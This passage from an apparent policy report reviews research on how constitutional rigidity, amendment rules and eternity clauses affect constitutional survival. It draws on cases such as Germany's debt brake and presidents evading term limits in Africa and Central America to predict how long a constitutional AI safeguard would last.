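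Fast technological change may be one reason countries replace rigid constitutions sooner. Elkins and colleagues argue that a rigid constitution may work well if technology changes slowly and badly if it changes fast. They point out that Germany's constitution of 1871 devoted 11 of its 78 articles to railroads and telegraphs. They did not test whether rapid technological change makes rigid constitutions end sooner. If it does, a constitution full of fixed rules about today's AI systems would be especially likely to be replaced early.

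### Norway and the United States

Norway's constitution dates from 1814, and only the American one is older. *Norway's Enduring Constitution* (Ginsburg and Melton, 2014), a bicentennial paper funded by Norway's foreign ministry, recommends Norway's as the better model of the two because of its flexibility. An amendment must be proposed before an election and then win two thirds of the votes in the new parliament. Norwegian scholars have counted 316 amendments, passed in 67 years. These gradually extended the vote from property owners and civil servants to all adults, loosened the ties between the state and the Lutheran church, and in 1851 ended a ban on Jews entering the country.

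The same amendment rule contains an early eternity clause, which forbids amendments that contradict the constitution's principles or alter its "spirit". Norway therefore shows that an unamendable core can coexist with frequent amendment for two centuries. But this core was vague enough to let Norway change from a country where the king chose the ministers into a parliamentary democracy. A precise ban on certain AI systems would leave much less room for adjustment.

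Luck and good decisions also helped Norway's constitution last. In 1940 the German occupiers demanded that King Haakon VII recognize a puppet government under Vidkun Quisling, and he refused. Ginsburg and Melton suggest that if he had agreed, Norwegians might have wanted a new constitution after the war.

The United States constitution is an exception to the theory because it has lasted even though it is short, it is very hard to amend, and a small group of men wrote it. In the chapter *What Makes Constitutions Endure?*, Elkins and colleagues compare it to Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who smoked for most of her life and lived to 122, which does not show that smoking is healthy. Ginsburg and Melton attribute the American exception to the courts, which updated the rules when amendments could not, and they doubt that most countries have courts able and willing to do this.

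### Replacement in Latin America

Gabriel Negretto (2011), a political scientist, asks why some Latin American countries replace their constitutions while others only amend them. Every country in the region has done one or the other since 1978. He argues the choice depends on how the constitution shares power, how often institutional crises occur, and whether politicians can get the changes they want through amendments or judicial interpretation.

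Negretto argues that where several parties share power, amendment is practical only if the procedure is relatively flexible. Otherwise, a divided congress has more reason to consider a new constitution. This supports the global finding and adds that how much a rigid rule increases the risk of replacement depends on who has to satisfy it.

### Nobody seems to have tested eternity clauses

The study does not show whether eternity clauses themselves shorten a constitution's life, because its model has no variable for them. The measure of flexibility is based on how many actors must approve an amendment, what majority the legislature needs and which bodies take part. A constitution with one unamendable article and an easy procedure for everything else would therefore count as flexible.

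There seems to be no published test of whether eternity clauses affect how long constitutions last. A simple comparison of lifespans would be misleading because eternity clauses became much more common after 1989, so many of the constitutions that contain them are too recent to have lasted long. A survival model could correct for that. Correcting for the circumstances in which countries adopt such clauses would be harder, since a constitution written after a dictatorship or a war is at unusual risk of failing whatever it says.

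The statistics so far are a stronger argument against making a whole constitution hard to amend than against making one AI safeguard unamendable. If legislators can easily amend everything else, a single eternity clause probably adds little to the risk that the constitution will be replaced, until somebody powerful badly wants to do what the clause forbids.

### How far to trust the finding on rigidity

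Part of the flexibility effect follows from the definitions. When a country with an easy amendment rule overhauls its constitution, it will usually follow that rule, and the study counts the overhaul as an amendment. A country with a very strict rule may have to go outside it to make the same changes, which the study counts as a replacement. South Korea's overhauls show how much can change without a replacement. Flexible constitutions may therefore last longer partly because they can be almost completely rewritten and still count as surviving, even if the rewrite removes an AI safeguard.

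Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Founders who trust each other may choose an easy amendment rule, and the constitution may then last because of their trust rather than the rule. The first draft measured flexibility by how often countries amended their constitutions, but a country in turmoil may not manage to amend its constitution. The second draft improved on this by estimating flexibility from the written procedure, though the procedure still reflects the politics of the people who chose it. The study controls for wealth, ethnic diversity, democracy and the age of the state, but other influences may go back much further. For this reason, *An Examination of the Long-Term Determinants of Constitutional Endurance* (Kyriacou and López Velásquez, 2015) extended the model to geography and historical legacies.

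Extremely rigid constitutions are probably rare in the data. One of the few examples the second draft mentions is Bolivia's constitution of 1828, which forbade any amendment for ten years. The comparison between 70% and 13% covers constitutions within one standard deviation of the average, so applying it to a total ban on amendment extends the trend well beyond most of the evidence. The risk might keep rising, or it might level off once amendment is practically impossible.

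Dictatorships make up a large part of the sample, and many of them discard constitutions easily. The Dominican Republic and Haiti alone account for 7% of the constitutions. This could distort the results if rigidity affected lifespan only where constitutions mattered little. However, when Elkins and colleagues modeled democracies and dictatorships separately, the design features had substantively the same effects. The finding therefore doesn't seem to result merely from including dictatorships, although the draft omits the separate estimates.

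### How long one clause lasts

A constitution's lifespan is a poor guide to the lifespan of any one clause, because drafters copy much from the constitution they are replacing. Elkins and colleagues compared old and new texts on 92 features. New constitutions had an average correlation of 0.53 with their predecessors, compared with 0.98 between a constitution's texts before and after a year with amendments. Replacement therefore changes a constitution much more than amendment does.

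The 0.53 does not mean that 53% of clauses survive a replacement, because even unrelated constitutions have many features in common. Nearly all of them set up a legislature and courts, for example. Ginsburg and Melton put the average similarity between any two constitutions in force at about 0.23, on a different index from the same research project. Neither number shows which clauses drafters keep. A familiar right with broad support is easy to copy. An AI safeguard would be much less likely to survive if the drafters had replaced the old constitution to escape that safeguard, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru to escape a limit on his presidential term.

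Suppose a country has a 4% chance each year of replacing a rigid constitution and a 0.7% chance of replacing a flexible one, as in the second draft's comparison. Suppose also that half of all new constitutions keep the AI safeguard, and that nobody can remove it from the rigid constitution by amendment. The rigid constitution then has a 2% chance of losing the safeguard each year. The flexible one has only about a 0.35% chance of losing it through replacement, but legislators can also remove it by amendment.

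The safeguard would last longer in the flexible constitution if the chance of removing it by amendment were below about 1.65% a year, or roughly an even chance of removal over 40 years. The risk could easily be lower than that for a popular safeguard. It might be much higher for one that hindered a large industry or an ambitious government, which would then be safer in the rigid constitution unless its opponents were willing to replace the whole constitution to remove it.

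## Statistics on amendment difficulty and amendment rates

How long an AI safeguard would last in a rigid or flexible constitution depends largely on how likely legislators are to remove it by amendment. Political scientists have tried to predict this by scoring how difficult amendment procedures are and comparing the scores with how often countries amend their constitutions. They disagree about how to score the procedures, and some doubt that the procedures affect amendment rates much.

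### Lutz's index

In 1994, the American political scientist Donald Lutz published an influential index of amendment difficulty in *Toward a Theory of Constitutional Amendment*. He compared the constitutions of the 50 US states with those of about 30 countries. He used the states' experience to estimate how much each step in a procedure, such as a two-thirds vote or a referendum, holds amendments back, and assigned each step points based on that estimate. A constitution's score is the total for all the steps it requires.

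On an index of amendment difficulty, a two-thirds vote in both chambers of a legislature adds 1.60 points, and ratification by three quarters of a country's states adds 3.50. The United States requires both and scores 5.10, while Germany requires only the two-thirds votes and scores 1.60. The 3.50 figure is less reliable because it can't come directly from the experience of American states, which have no member states of their own.

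Lutz found that countries and states amended their constitutions less often when the procedure was harder and more often when the text was longer. The usual explanation for the second finding is that a longer text contains more provisions that can go out of date.

Pew Research Center's *Hardest and easiest national constitutions to amend* applies Lutz's scoring to 106 democracies, using the easiest amendment route each constitution offers. Micronesia's constitution is the hardest to amend, with a score of 6.00, followed by those of the United States at 5.10, Switzerland at 4.75 and Australia at 4.65. All four countries are federations whose states or cantons have a say in amendments.

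### Amendment culture

Ginsburg and Melton (2014), in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?*, challenged the use of indices to measure amendment difficulty. They compared the existing indices and found that only three pairs had a correlation above 0.5, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. One pair was negatively correlated, so constitutions that ranked as harder to amend on one index tended to rank as easier on the other.

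Ginsburg and Melton then used data on 790 past and present constitutions to predict amendment rates from the required majority, the number of bodies that must approve, and other features. No feature of the procedure had a statistically significant effect. Higher voting thresholds were even associated with more amendments, the opposite of what one would expect. The best predictor was how often the country had amended its previous constitution. They took this as a sign of amendment culture, meaning shared attitudes about how desirable it is to amend the constitution, whatever the issue.

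This result raises doubts about an earlier study of constitutional lifespans that the same two scholars wrote with Zachary Elkins. That study estimated flexibility from written procedures, and if those procedures barely predict amendments, it is unclear what the estimate measured. Contiades and Fotiadou reviewed both works in *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability* and treated amendment culture as a correction to the lifespan study.

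Past amendment rates are a crude measure of amendment culture, though. The only earlier constitution of the United States, the Articles of Confederation, lasted eight years without an amendment. American amendment culture therefore counts as fossilized on this measure, according to *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?*, an article in the California Law Review. But eight years in the 1780s seem a poor guide to what Americans think about amendments now.

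*What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?* (Tarabar and Young, 2021) tried to measure culture more directly, using survey-based scores of national attitudes for up to 128 constitutional periods in 54 countries. Individualistic societies amended more often, and societies uncomfortable with uncertainty amended less. When the analysis accounted for these attitudes, a country's past amendment rate no longer reliably predicted its current one.

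### Tsebelis's reply

In *Changing the Rules* (2025), the political scientist George Tsebelis gives the most thorough defense of the view that amendment rules affect amendment rates, and raises several objections to the argument from culture. Countries often copy the amendment rule from their old constitution into the new one, so a steady amendment rate may reflect a steady rule. The old rule also helped produce the old amendment rate, so a statistical model that includes the old rate can hide the rule's effect. Tsebelis simulated data in which amendment rules had real effects, fitted a model like Ginsburg and Melton's, and found that most of the effects disappeared or changed direction.

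His own theory is about which provisions a given group of politicians could change. Suppose seven legislators have preferred limits on AI that run evenly from 1 (very loose) to 7 (very strict), and that an amendment needs five votes. If the constitution sets the limit at 2, the five legislators from 3 to 7 can tighten it. If it sets the limit at 3, only four want it tighter and two want it looser, so it stays, as does any limit from 3 to 5. If an amendment needs six votes, any limit from 2 to 6 can't be changed. *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity* (Tsebelis, 2025), a chapter of the book, calls this range the core.

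The core depends on both the amendment rule and what politicians want. In one of the chapter's examples, five of the seven legislators shift their views far in the same direction. If amendments require five votes, only a small part of the old core becomes open to change. If they require six, none of it does, because at least one of the two legislators who haven't moved must still agree. A supermajority rule therefore protects a safeguard well while some parties still support it, but not once nearly all of them want to remove it.

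Adding a requirement can never make a constitution easier to amend, though it may make no difference if the new body wants the same things as the existing ones, and adding an alternative procedure can never make amendment harder. For example, if drafters protect an AI safeguard with a two-thirds vote but let a simple majority suspend it in an emergency, the safeguard is only as secure as the emergency procedure makes it.

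Tsebelis expects rigid constitutions to have few amendments, and flexible ones to have many or few depending on whether anyone wants to change them. Earlier researchers mostly looked for a linear relationship between difficulty and amendment rates, an approach that would miss this pattern.

### How the veto-player index works

Politicians' preferences are hard to compare across countries, so Tsebelis leaves them out of the index and scores only the written rules. He adds up the share of votes required in each elected body that must approve an amendment, or in a referendum, so a simple majority adds 0.5 and a two-thirds majority 0.667. A second chamber counts only to the extent that its party makeup differs from the first chamber's. Minor complications, such as a waiting period, add 0.01 each, and alternative routes subtract 0.01 each.

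Tsebelis scores the difficulty of amending Germany's constitution at 0.864, slightly below the average of 0.89 for the 103 democracies in the study. An amendment needs two thirds of both chambers, whose party makeup differed by 0.281 in 2013. Two thirds of 1.281 is 0.854, and Tsebelis adds 0.01 because the majority is of all members, not just those present. The United States scores 1.489, which is 0.749 for the two chambers plus 0.75 for the states, after small adjustments.

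The index doesn't count special procedures for amending particular articles, so the eternity clause adds nothing to Germany's score, and the study can't show how well such clauses work. It is much better evidence about provisions that are hard but not impossible to amend.

The study measures amendment rates as the share of a country's democratic years in which it amended its constitution. The average democracy did so in one year out of four. Experts on individual countries also rated each year's amendments as insignificant, significant or exceptional, and the research team did the rating where it found no outside expert.

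The results support the theory fairly well. Tsebelis (2025) reports in *Appendix 6.A.1* that more rigid constitutions had fewer amendments of every kind. The table uses these estimates to compare two hypothetical countries. The first requires a two-thirds vote of all members of a single chamber to amend its constitution, which gives it a score of 0.677. The second also requires a referendum, which raises its score to 1.177.

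| Type of amendment | Two-thirds vote only | Two-thirds vote and referendum |
|---|---|---|
| Any | One year in 3 | One year in 6 |
| Significant or exceptional | One year in 7 | One year in 13 |
| Exceptional | One year in 20 | One year in 46 |

A referendum requirement roughly halves the predicted amendment rate. Rates also varied less among rigid constitutions, as Tsebelis predicted, but the difference was statistically clear only for the more important amendments.

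As in the lifespan study, cause and effect are hard to separate, because politicians who dislike amendments may choose a strict rule. Tsebelis and his critics may both be partly right.

### Where the rankings disagree

The next table compares four countries on both indices. The veto-player scores are from *Appendix II* (Tsebelis, 2025), and the predicted shares of years with an amendment are calculated from the estimates for amendments of all kinds. The actual shares run to 2013 and are based on ratification dates for the United States and on the study's list of amendment years, *Appendix I* (Tsebelis, 2025), for the other three countries.

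| Country | Lutz's scoring | Veto-player index | Predicted share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.10 | 1.489 | 8% | 7% |
| Switzerland | 4.75 | 0.990 | 22% | 86% |
| Australia | 4.65 | 1.093 | 19% | 7% |
| Germany | 1.60 | 0.864 | 26% | 52% |

Switzerland has the third-hardest constitution to amend among democracies on Lutz's scoring, but nearly 40 countries rank above it on Tsebelis's. Denmark has the highest veto-player score in the appendix, at 1.51, but isn't among the ten hardest on Pew's list. Germany's rank also varies between indices, and one described in the California Law Review article puts it in the hardest group with the United States.

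Part of the disagreement comes from small scoring decisions. In both Switzerland and Australia, an amendment needs a national majority of voters and majorities in most of the cantons or states. Tsebelis adds 0.5 to the score for the Swiss cantons but only 0.01 for the Australian states. Yet the Australian requirement has blocked several proposals that a national majority supported.

Actual amendment rates are a bigger problem for both indices. Switzerland and Australia have similar scores on each, yet the Swiss amended their constitution in 12 of the 14 years from 2000 to 2013, while the Australians amended theirs in 8 of 113 years. Swiss citizens can propose amendments themselves by collecting signatures, and they vote on national questions several times a year. In Australia, only parliament can put an amendment to a referendum, and voters usually reject it. Institutions explain some of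 this difference, but much of it looks like what Ginsburg and Melton mean by culture.

The same AI safeguard, with the same amendment procedure, could therefore be far more vulnerable to amendment in one country than in another. Drafters would learn more from their own country's record of amendments than from its international ranking for amendment difficulty.

### Long constitutions that change often

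The legal scholar Mila Versteeg and the political scientist Emily Zackin argued in *Constitutions Unentrenched* (2016) that most democracies now have long, detailed constitutions and amend them often. Many American states do the same. Alabama's constitution of 1901, for example, was amended more than 900 times. Lawyers, by contrast, traditionally admire constitutions that are short, general and hard to amend.

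Versteeg and Zackin see detailed, frequently amended constitutions as another way to control a government. The people who make a constitution have to rely on politicians and judges to carry it out, and those officials may use vague provisions to pursue other aims. The traditional answer is to entrench the provisions and trust the courts to interpret them well. The alternative is to give officials detailed instructions and change the instructions whenever officials find a way around them. Frequent revision also reduces the power of past generations over the living.

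Tsebelis thinks long constitutions are worse. *Time Inconsistency and Other Correlates of Constitutional Length* (Tsebelis, 2025) compares each country's amendment rate with the rate expected from its amendment procedure. The gap tends to be larger in countries with longer constitutions. Doubling the length is associated with roughly one more year per decade in which the constitution is amended, although length explains only 8% of the variation among the 100 democracies studied. Tsebelis interprets the gap as a sign that founders locked in details that their successors had to work hard to change. Longer constitutions also tend to belong to poorer and more corrupt countries.

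The link with corruption doesn't settle the argument, because causation could run the other way. Citizens who distrust their officials have more reason to write detailed instructions for them, as Versteeg and Zackin's theory would predict.

The disagreement affects whether an AI clause should name a number, such as a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. On Versteeg and Zackin's view, the number is useful because a regulator who is too friendly with AI companies can't weaken it through interpretation, and voters can update it.

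However, their approach protects against disloyal officials, not against a majority that has changed its mind. It also works only if somebody other than those officials controls the amendments. A detailed clause does little to restrain a parliament that can amend the constitution by itself. In a country like Switzerland, where amendments go to the voters, a detailed AI clause could restrain both parliament and regulators, as long as voters kept paying attention. Even there, votes alone would probably be too slow to keep a number in the clause up to date, because they take time to organize and AI systems improve every few months.

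### Seventy amendments in Germany

Germany has amended its constitution often, even though each amendment needs a two-thirds majority in both chambers of parliament. Parliament has made around 70 amendments since 1949, according to *Does Germany's Basic Law need an update*. One lowered the voting age from 21 to 18, and another made environmental protection a national objective in 1994.

The Basic Law has been amended often, probably mainly because the two largest political groups, the Christian Democrats and the Social Democrats, could usually reach a two-thirds majority together and were often willing to bargain. It is also very detailed, especially about how powers and taxes are divided between the federation and the states, so ordinary reforms often require an amendment. Dieter Grimm, the former constitutional judge, told Kipp that the many amendments were not a response to existential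 challenges to the constitutional order.

Up to 2013, Germany amended the Basic Law in 34 of its 65 years, about twice the rate its veto-player score predicts. But the single expert who rated the German amendments considered them insignificant in 27 of those 34 years. Significant or exceptional amendments therefore occurred in seven years, or 11% of the 65, close to the 12% the score predicts. The two-thirds rule seems to have done little to stop minor changes, and German politicians changed the important parts about as rarely as politicians elsewhere with similar rules.

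This conclusion depends on debatable ratings. The expert put 2009 in the lowest class, even though Germany adopted one of the most consequential rules in its economic policy that year.

### The debt brake

Germany's debt brake, a limit on government borrowing, is a good example of what happens to a detailed policy rule in a constitution. The governing coalition of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats wrote it into Articles 109 and 115 of the Basic Law in 2009, after the financial crisis had pushed up public debt. It limits the federal government's structural deficit (the deficit adjusted for the state of the economy) to 0.35% of GDP. The states could run no structural deficit. The limits took full effect for the federal government in 2016 and for the states in 2020.

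In a natural disaster or another unusual emergency beyond the state's control, a majority of the Bundestag's members can suspend the debt brake's borrowing limit if they also adopt a repayment plan. Parliament did this for the pandemic in 2020 and again in the following years. In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, it also amended the constitution to allow a €100 billion fund for the armed forces outside the debt brake.

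The debt brake clearly constrained what governments did, and the government's attempt to get around it without an amendment failed. The government moved its unused permission to borrow €60 billion for the pandemic into a fund for climate policy, but on 15 November 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court declared the move void. The ruling left a large funding gap in the government's plans, and a year later the coalition broke up in a dispute over the budget.

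An election followed on 23 February 2025. The Christian Democrats won after campaigning to keep the debt brake, but their leader, Friedrich Merz, soon agreed with the Social Democrats to loosen it, mainly to pay for defense. The two parties and the Greens together had two thirds of the outgoing Bundestag, but they would fall a few seats short in the new one because the far-right AfD and the Left party had won more than a third of the seats between them.

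Under the Basic Law, the old Bundestag keeps its full powers until the new one meets. Merz and his partners therefore called the outgoing members back, and the Constitutional Court refused to stop them. On 18 March the old Bundestag passed the amendment by 512 votes to 206, with 489 needed. The Bundesrat approved it three days later with 53 of its 69 votes, and the new Bundestag met on 25 March.

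The amendment exempts most spending on defense and related security above 1% of GDP. It allows a separate €500 billion fund for infrastructure and climate policy and lets the states together borrow up to 0.35% of GDP a year. The Greens, whose votes were essential, secured €100 billion of the fund for climate policy.

The two-thirds rule kept the limit in place for 16 years and forced those who wanted to loosen it to bargain with another party. But it did not ensure that the newly elected parliament supported the change. Merz lawfully used the outgoing parliament, which let him avoid needing two-thirds of the new one a week later. Drafters could prevent this for an AI safeguard by barring amendments between an election and the new parliament's first meeting.

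The debt brake did fairly well on the three tests of survival. The 0.35% limit is still in the text, it still applies to much of the budget, and nobody had to replace the constitution to escape it. The court had made the limit harder to evade, so politicians amended the constitution. If the limit had been unamendable, they would have had to choose between leaving the armed forces short of money, defying the court and seeking a new constitution.

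### Predictions for an AI clause

These studies suggest that an AI clause that can only be amended by a supermajority would last longer than a statute, but would seldom stay unchanged for decades if it was detailed and expensive to obey. Parliament has never changed Article 5 of the Basic Law, which protects free expression. It changed Article 115, on federal borrowing, in 1969, 2009 and 2025, which is about 4% of the years since 1949. Amending either article takes the same two-thirds majority, so their content must explain much of the difference. A ban on AI systems deciding criminal cases would probably fare more like Article 5, and a limit on computing power more like Article 115.

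Amendments can also strengthen a clause, as the 2009 amendment did by making the borrowing limit stricter. If legislators weakened an AI clause, they seem more likely to add an exemption than to repeal it, because a two-thirds majority is easier to assemble for an exception than for abandoning the principle. Defense would be an obvious candidate for an exemption. Parties that had disagreed for years about the debt brake agreed on one when they thought Germany's security was at stake, and they might do the same for a limit on military AI.

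Requiring a referendum as well might halve the rate of amendment, if the average across countries is a guide. It would slow amendments that improve the safeguards as much as those that add exemptions. The prediction applies to constitutions as a whole, and individual countries, such as Switzerland and Australia, can depart far from it.

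## Leaders who faced unamendable clauses

Amendment rates are of little use for studying eternity clauses, because these clauses forbid the amendments that researchers would count. Better evidence comes from cases where a powerful person badly wanted something a clause prohibited, and many of these cases involve presidential term limits. Several countries in Central America and French-speaking Africa made the limit unamendable and then had presidents who wanted to stay in office past it.

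### Sixty attempts to stay in office

Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, surveyed nearly every country that had a presidential term limit at some point after 2000. They found 234 cases, in 106 countries, where a president's last permitted term was due to end by August 2018. They counted formal moves to stay in office, such as a bill or a lawsuit, as attempts, and informal moves if the president took concrete steps and the idea caused serious unrest.

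The study found 60 attempts by presidents to stay past their last term. About a third of the presidents who reached the end of their last term tried to stay, and outside the strongest democracies about half did. Sixty is about a quarter of the 234 presidents studied, presumably because many lost office before their last term ran out. Leaders who had first come to power through elections made 46 of the attempts. None of the leaders who tried to stay simply ignored the constitution. The table counts each attempt once, by its main method.

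| Method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Adopt a new constitution and restart the count of terms | 5 | 5 |
| Have a court reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Install a stand-in and govern through them | 6 | 2 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 |

Presidents have used a new constitution to get around term limits in only five cases, and it worked each time, although one of the five still lost office. Senegal's Abdoulaye Wade persuaded the Constitutional Council that his first term did not count, then lost the 2012 election. Versteeg and colleagues doubt that many presidents would start writing a constitution just to stay in power, because the drafters are hard to control. Robert Mugabe allowed a new constitution in Zimbabwe, and it introduced the country's first presidential term limit.

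Popular resistance caused most of the failures. In Burkina Faso and Paraguay, protesters set fire to the legislature. Courts helped in some way in 30% of the successful attempts, and the only court that stopped a president was Colombia's, in 2010. Sometimes an ordinary supermajority rule was enough to block an attempt. In Malawi in 2002, a proposal to abolish the presidential term limit fell three votes short of two thirds of parliament, after eight members of President Bakili Muluzi's own party campaigned against it.

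These counts mix unamendable limits with ordinary ones, so they can't show whether unamendability helps. The recent trend in Africa is discouraging for both kinds. According to the Africa Center's *Term Limit Evasions and Coups in Africa* (2024), an earlier trend toward compliance reversed in 2015, and by June 2024 leaders of 14 African countries had held power for more than two terms after evading limits.

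### Replacing the constitution

Niger's 1999 constitution allowed a president two five-year terms, and Article 136 made that limit unamendable. The same article protected the secular state and an amnesty for those behind the coups of 1996 and 1999. President Mamadou Tandja was due to leave office in December 2009. That May he announced a referendum to give him three more years, during which Niger would adopt a constitution without a term limit.

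Members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court about the plan, and on 25 May it advised that the president could not go ahead. Radujko's master's thesis, *The Effect of Unamendable Presidential Term Limits in Francophone Africa* (2020), sets out the court's reasoning. The judges thought a country could get a new constitution in only two ways. It could adopt one when none was in force, for example because the state was new or a coup had removed the old one, or it could revise the existing constitution from beginning to end. Tandja's plan was a revision, so Article 136 applied. He had also sworn to uphold the constitution he now proposed to replace.

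On this reasoning, a president cannot escape an eternity clause by changing the rest of the constitution at the same time. The people could still use their constituent power, but only to make a real break with the old order.

Tandja dissolved parliament the next day. On 12 June the court annulled his decree calling the referendum. According to a summary of the decision by Kone (2017), a court official, the court did so because the decree amounted to a complete revision outside the required procedure. Tandja dismissed the judges, appointed new ones and ruled by decree. The opposition boycotted the August referendum, and officials reported that about 90% of voters approved. The regional bloc ECOWAS suspended Niger, and the United States and the European Union froze aid. Soldiers overthrew Tandja on 18 February 2010.

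Niger's next constitution restored the two-term limit and the ban on amending it. It also forbade presidents to extend a term "for any reason whatsoever". Radujko credits the court with helping to stop Tandja. That seems generous, since Tandja held his referendum and it took a coup to remove him, but the rulings gave his opponents at home and abroad a clear legal argument. Mahamadou Issoufou, who won the presidency in 2011, left after two terms. In 2023 another coup, which was not about term limits, ended that constitution too.

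Congo-Brazzaville had a similar clause but a very different court. Its constitution limited presidents to two seven-year terms, barred candidates over 70 and made the number of terms unamendable. Radujko points out that it did not protect the length of a term, so an amendment could have extended a second term to 50 years. Denis Sassou Nguesso had ruled from 1979 to 1992 and again since 1997. He would be 72 at the next election, in 2016, and wanted a new constitution.

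On 17 September 2015 the Constitutional Court approved the president's plan for a referendum. It relied on an article that let the president put legislation to the voters, and ignored the amendment rule and the eternity clause. The judges wrote of "the evolution of the institutions of the Republic" and never used the word "revision".

Protests followed, and ACLED, which records political violence, ranked that October among the country's most violent months since 2002. Officials reported that 92.96% voted in favor, according to *Constitution du Congo (2015)* (2015) on MJP, a French website that collects constitutions. The new text allowed three five-year terms and dropped the age limit. It kept an eternity clause that protected the republic and the secular state but no longer mentioned presidential terms. Sassou Nguesso won in 2016 and again in 2021. After the election of 15 March 2026, he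 took the oath again at age 82, in a ceremony that Africa Intelligence's *Behind the scenes of Sassou's rocky inauguration* (2026) described as full of technical glitches.

Guinea's president, Alpha Condé, did the same in 2020. The 2010 constitution limited presidents to two five-year terms and forbade amending the number or length of terms. During his second term, Condé held a referendum on a new constitution on 22 March 2020. The opposition boycotted it, and security forces killed protesters. The new constitution also had a two-term limit, but Condé's supporters argued that the count had restarted, and he won a third term that October. On 5 September 2021, Colonel Mamady Doumbouya's special forces overthrew him and dissolved the constitution. Doumbouya promised not to run for president, but after Guinea adopted another constitution in 2025, he ran and won.

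These are the clearest cases of presidents replacing a constitution to escape an unamendable clause. Versteeg and colleagues think Tandja probably designed his plan to get around the ban on amendment. It is less clear that the constitutions would have survived without the ban. In Niger, an amendment needed the support of three quarters of parliament just to be considered, and enough members opposed Tandja to take the matter to court, so he might have tried to replace the constitution anyway. The clause seems to have mattered more in Congo, where Sassou Nguesso's party dominated parliament and he could probably have amended an ordinary term limit easily.

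The Congolese replacement was also selective, keeping other unamendable principles but removing the one in the president's way. A government that replaced a constitution to escape an AI safeguard could do the same. Most citizens might notice little difference, which would make it easier to win public support for the replacement.

Some presidents stayed in office past an unamendable term limit without amending or replacing the constitution. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the number and length of presidential terms were unamendable, and Joseph Kabila's second term ended in December 2016. The electoral commission said it could not hold an election in time. The Constitutional Court let Kabila stay, relying on an article that kept a president in office until a successor took over. He stayed about two extra years, but after large protests and a deal with the opposition, he did not run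 again.

### Honduras sets its clause aside

The Honduran constitution of 1982 limited presidents to one four-year term and made that rule unamendable. Anyone who advocated changing it was barred from public office for ten years and could lose their citizenship.

In 2009 President Manuel Zelaya planned a poll on whether to hold a vote on a constituent assembly. The courts and Congress opposed it, and his opponents suspected that he wanted another term. Zelaya denied this, and the assembly vote would have fallen on the same day as the election of his successor. On 28 June defenders of the unamendable term limit broke the constitutional order to protect it, when soldiers seized Zelaya and flew him to Costa Rica.

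Honduras's Congress removed several constitutional judges in 2012. On 22 April 2015 the Constitutional Chamber of the Supreme Court ruled on two challenges to the presidential term limit, one from a former president and one from fifteen members of Congress. The judges reasoned that human rights treaties the country had ratified before 1982 already bound the drafters of the constitution. Under those treaties, the state could restrict political rights only for a pressing public need and in proportion to it. The judges saw no such need after ten successful elections. They set the limit aside, and President Juan Orlando Hernández began a second term in January 2018.

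The court had in effect found part of the original constitution unconstitutional. An eternity clause restrains people who amend a constitution, but nobody had amended this one. Companies could use the same argument against an AI safeguard by claiming that a ban on publishing certain models violates a treaty right to free expression. Their claim would probably be more natural than a president's, since few people consider a second presidential term a human right.

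Nicaragua's Supreme Court made a related argument in 2009, in favor of President Daniel Ortega. The country had added its term limit by amendment in 1995. The court held that the original 1987 constitution, which had no limit, expressed a higher authority and overrode the amendment. Courts could strike down an AI safeguard added by amendment in the same way, because the theory that lets them defend founding principles against amendments can also apply to amendments that add protections.

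### El Salvador amends what it could not amend

Since 1841, El Salvador has tried to stop presidents from staying on. In *From Term Limits to No Limits*, Olmedo (2025) recounts that the constitution of 1886 made its ban on consecutive re-election unamendable. The dictator Maximiliano Hernández Martínez replaced that constitution in 1939 with one that kept the ban but exempted him. After his regime collapsed in 1944, the country restored the 1886 constitution, including its eternity clause.

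The present constitution, from 1983, contained six protections. One took political rights away from citizens who promoted re-election, and another made it a duty to rise up if a president violated alternation, the principle that the presidency must change hands. Article 248 banned amendments to the rules on alternation. In 2020 the Supreme Court's Constitutional Chamber confirmed that a president had to sit out two full terms before running again, and that nobody could amend this rule.

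On 1 May 2021 a new legislature, which supported President Nayib Bukele, dismissed all the judges of that chamber and appointed others the same day, without following the required selection procedure. Four months later the new judges ruled that a sitting president could seek a second consecutive term. They reasoned that the ban applied to the previous president, not the present one. Bukele ran in February 2024 and won. Confidencial, a Central American news outlet, reported that he was asked during that election about allowing indefinite re-election and said he didn't think a constitutional reform was necessary.

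Amendments still needed the approval of two successive legislatures. In April 2024 the outgoing legislature voted to let a single legislature amend the constitution, and its successor ratified this in January 2025. Both left the ban on changing the re-election rules in place. On 31 July 2025 the legislature changed those rules anyway, by 57 votes to 3, in under four hours. Presidents may now run as often as they like, for terms of six years instead of five, and can win without a runoff. According to International IDEA's *El Salvador* (2025), the package also cut Bukele's current term by two years so that all national elections would fall in 2027.

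Supporters said that fewer elections would save money and that voters could still remove a president. Two analysts made the second argument in *Indefinite Presidential Reelection Does Not Disrupt the Alternation of Power* (El Salvador in English, 2025). That argument would be more convincing if people felt free to oppose the president. Olmedo cites polling in which 67.3% of Salvadorans had some or a lot of confidence in Bukele, but 57.9% thought they could well suffer for criticizing him or the government.

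LatinNews' *Bukele removes final obstacle to indefinite rule* (2025) concluded that "no amount of constitutional padlocks can stop a determined autocrat." El Salvador supports that claim better than most countries. The decisive step was the dismissal of the judges in 2021, after which the number of protections hardly mattered. Bukele's allies broke the eternity clause without first deleting it.

### Did Bangladesh's clause contribute to the break of 2024?

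In 2011, Sheikh Hasina's government added an eternity clause, Article 7B, to Bangladesh's constitution. It froze much of the constitution in the form her party preferred and did not obstruct her. Sarker reports that one critic, Rokeya Chowdhury, called the frozen part "a Constitution inside of a Constitution". The same amendment added Article 7A, which punished attempts to abrogate or suspend the constitution by force or other unconstitutional means.

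The protesters in the 2024 uprising don't seem to have wanted anything that Article 7B blocked, which suggests that it did not help cause the uprising. They first opposed a quota that reserved government jobs for descendants of those who fought for independence in 1971. The government could change the quota without amending the constitution. After security forces killed hundreds of people, the protesters demanded that Hasina resign, and on 5 August she fled to India.

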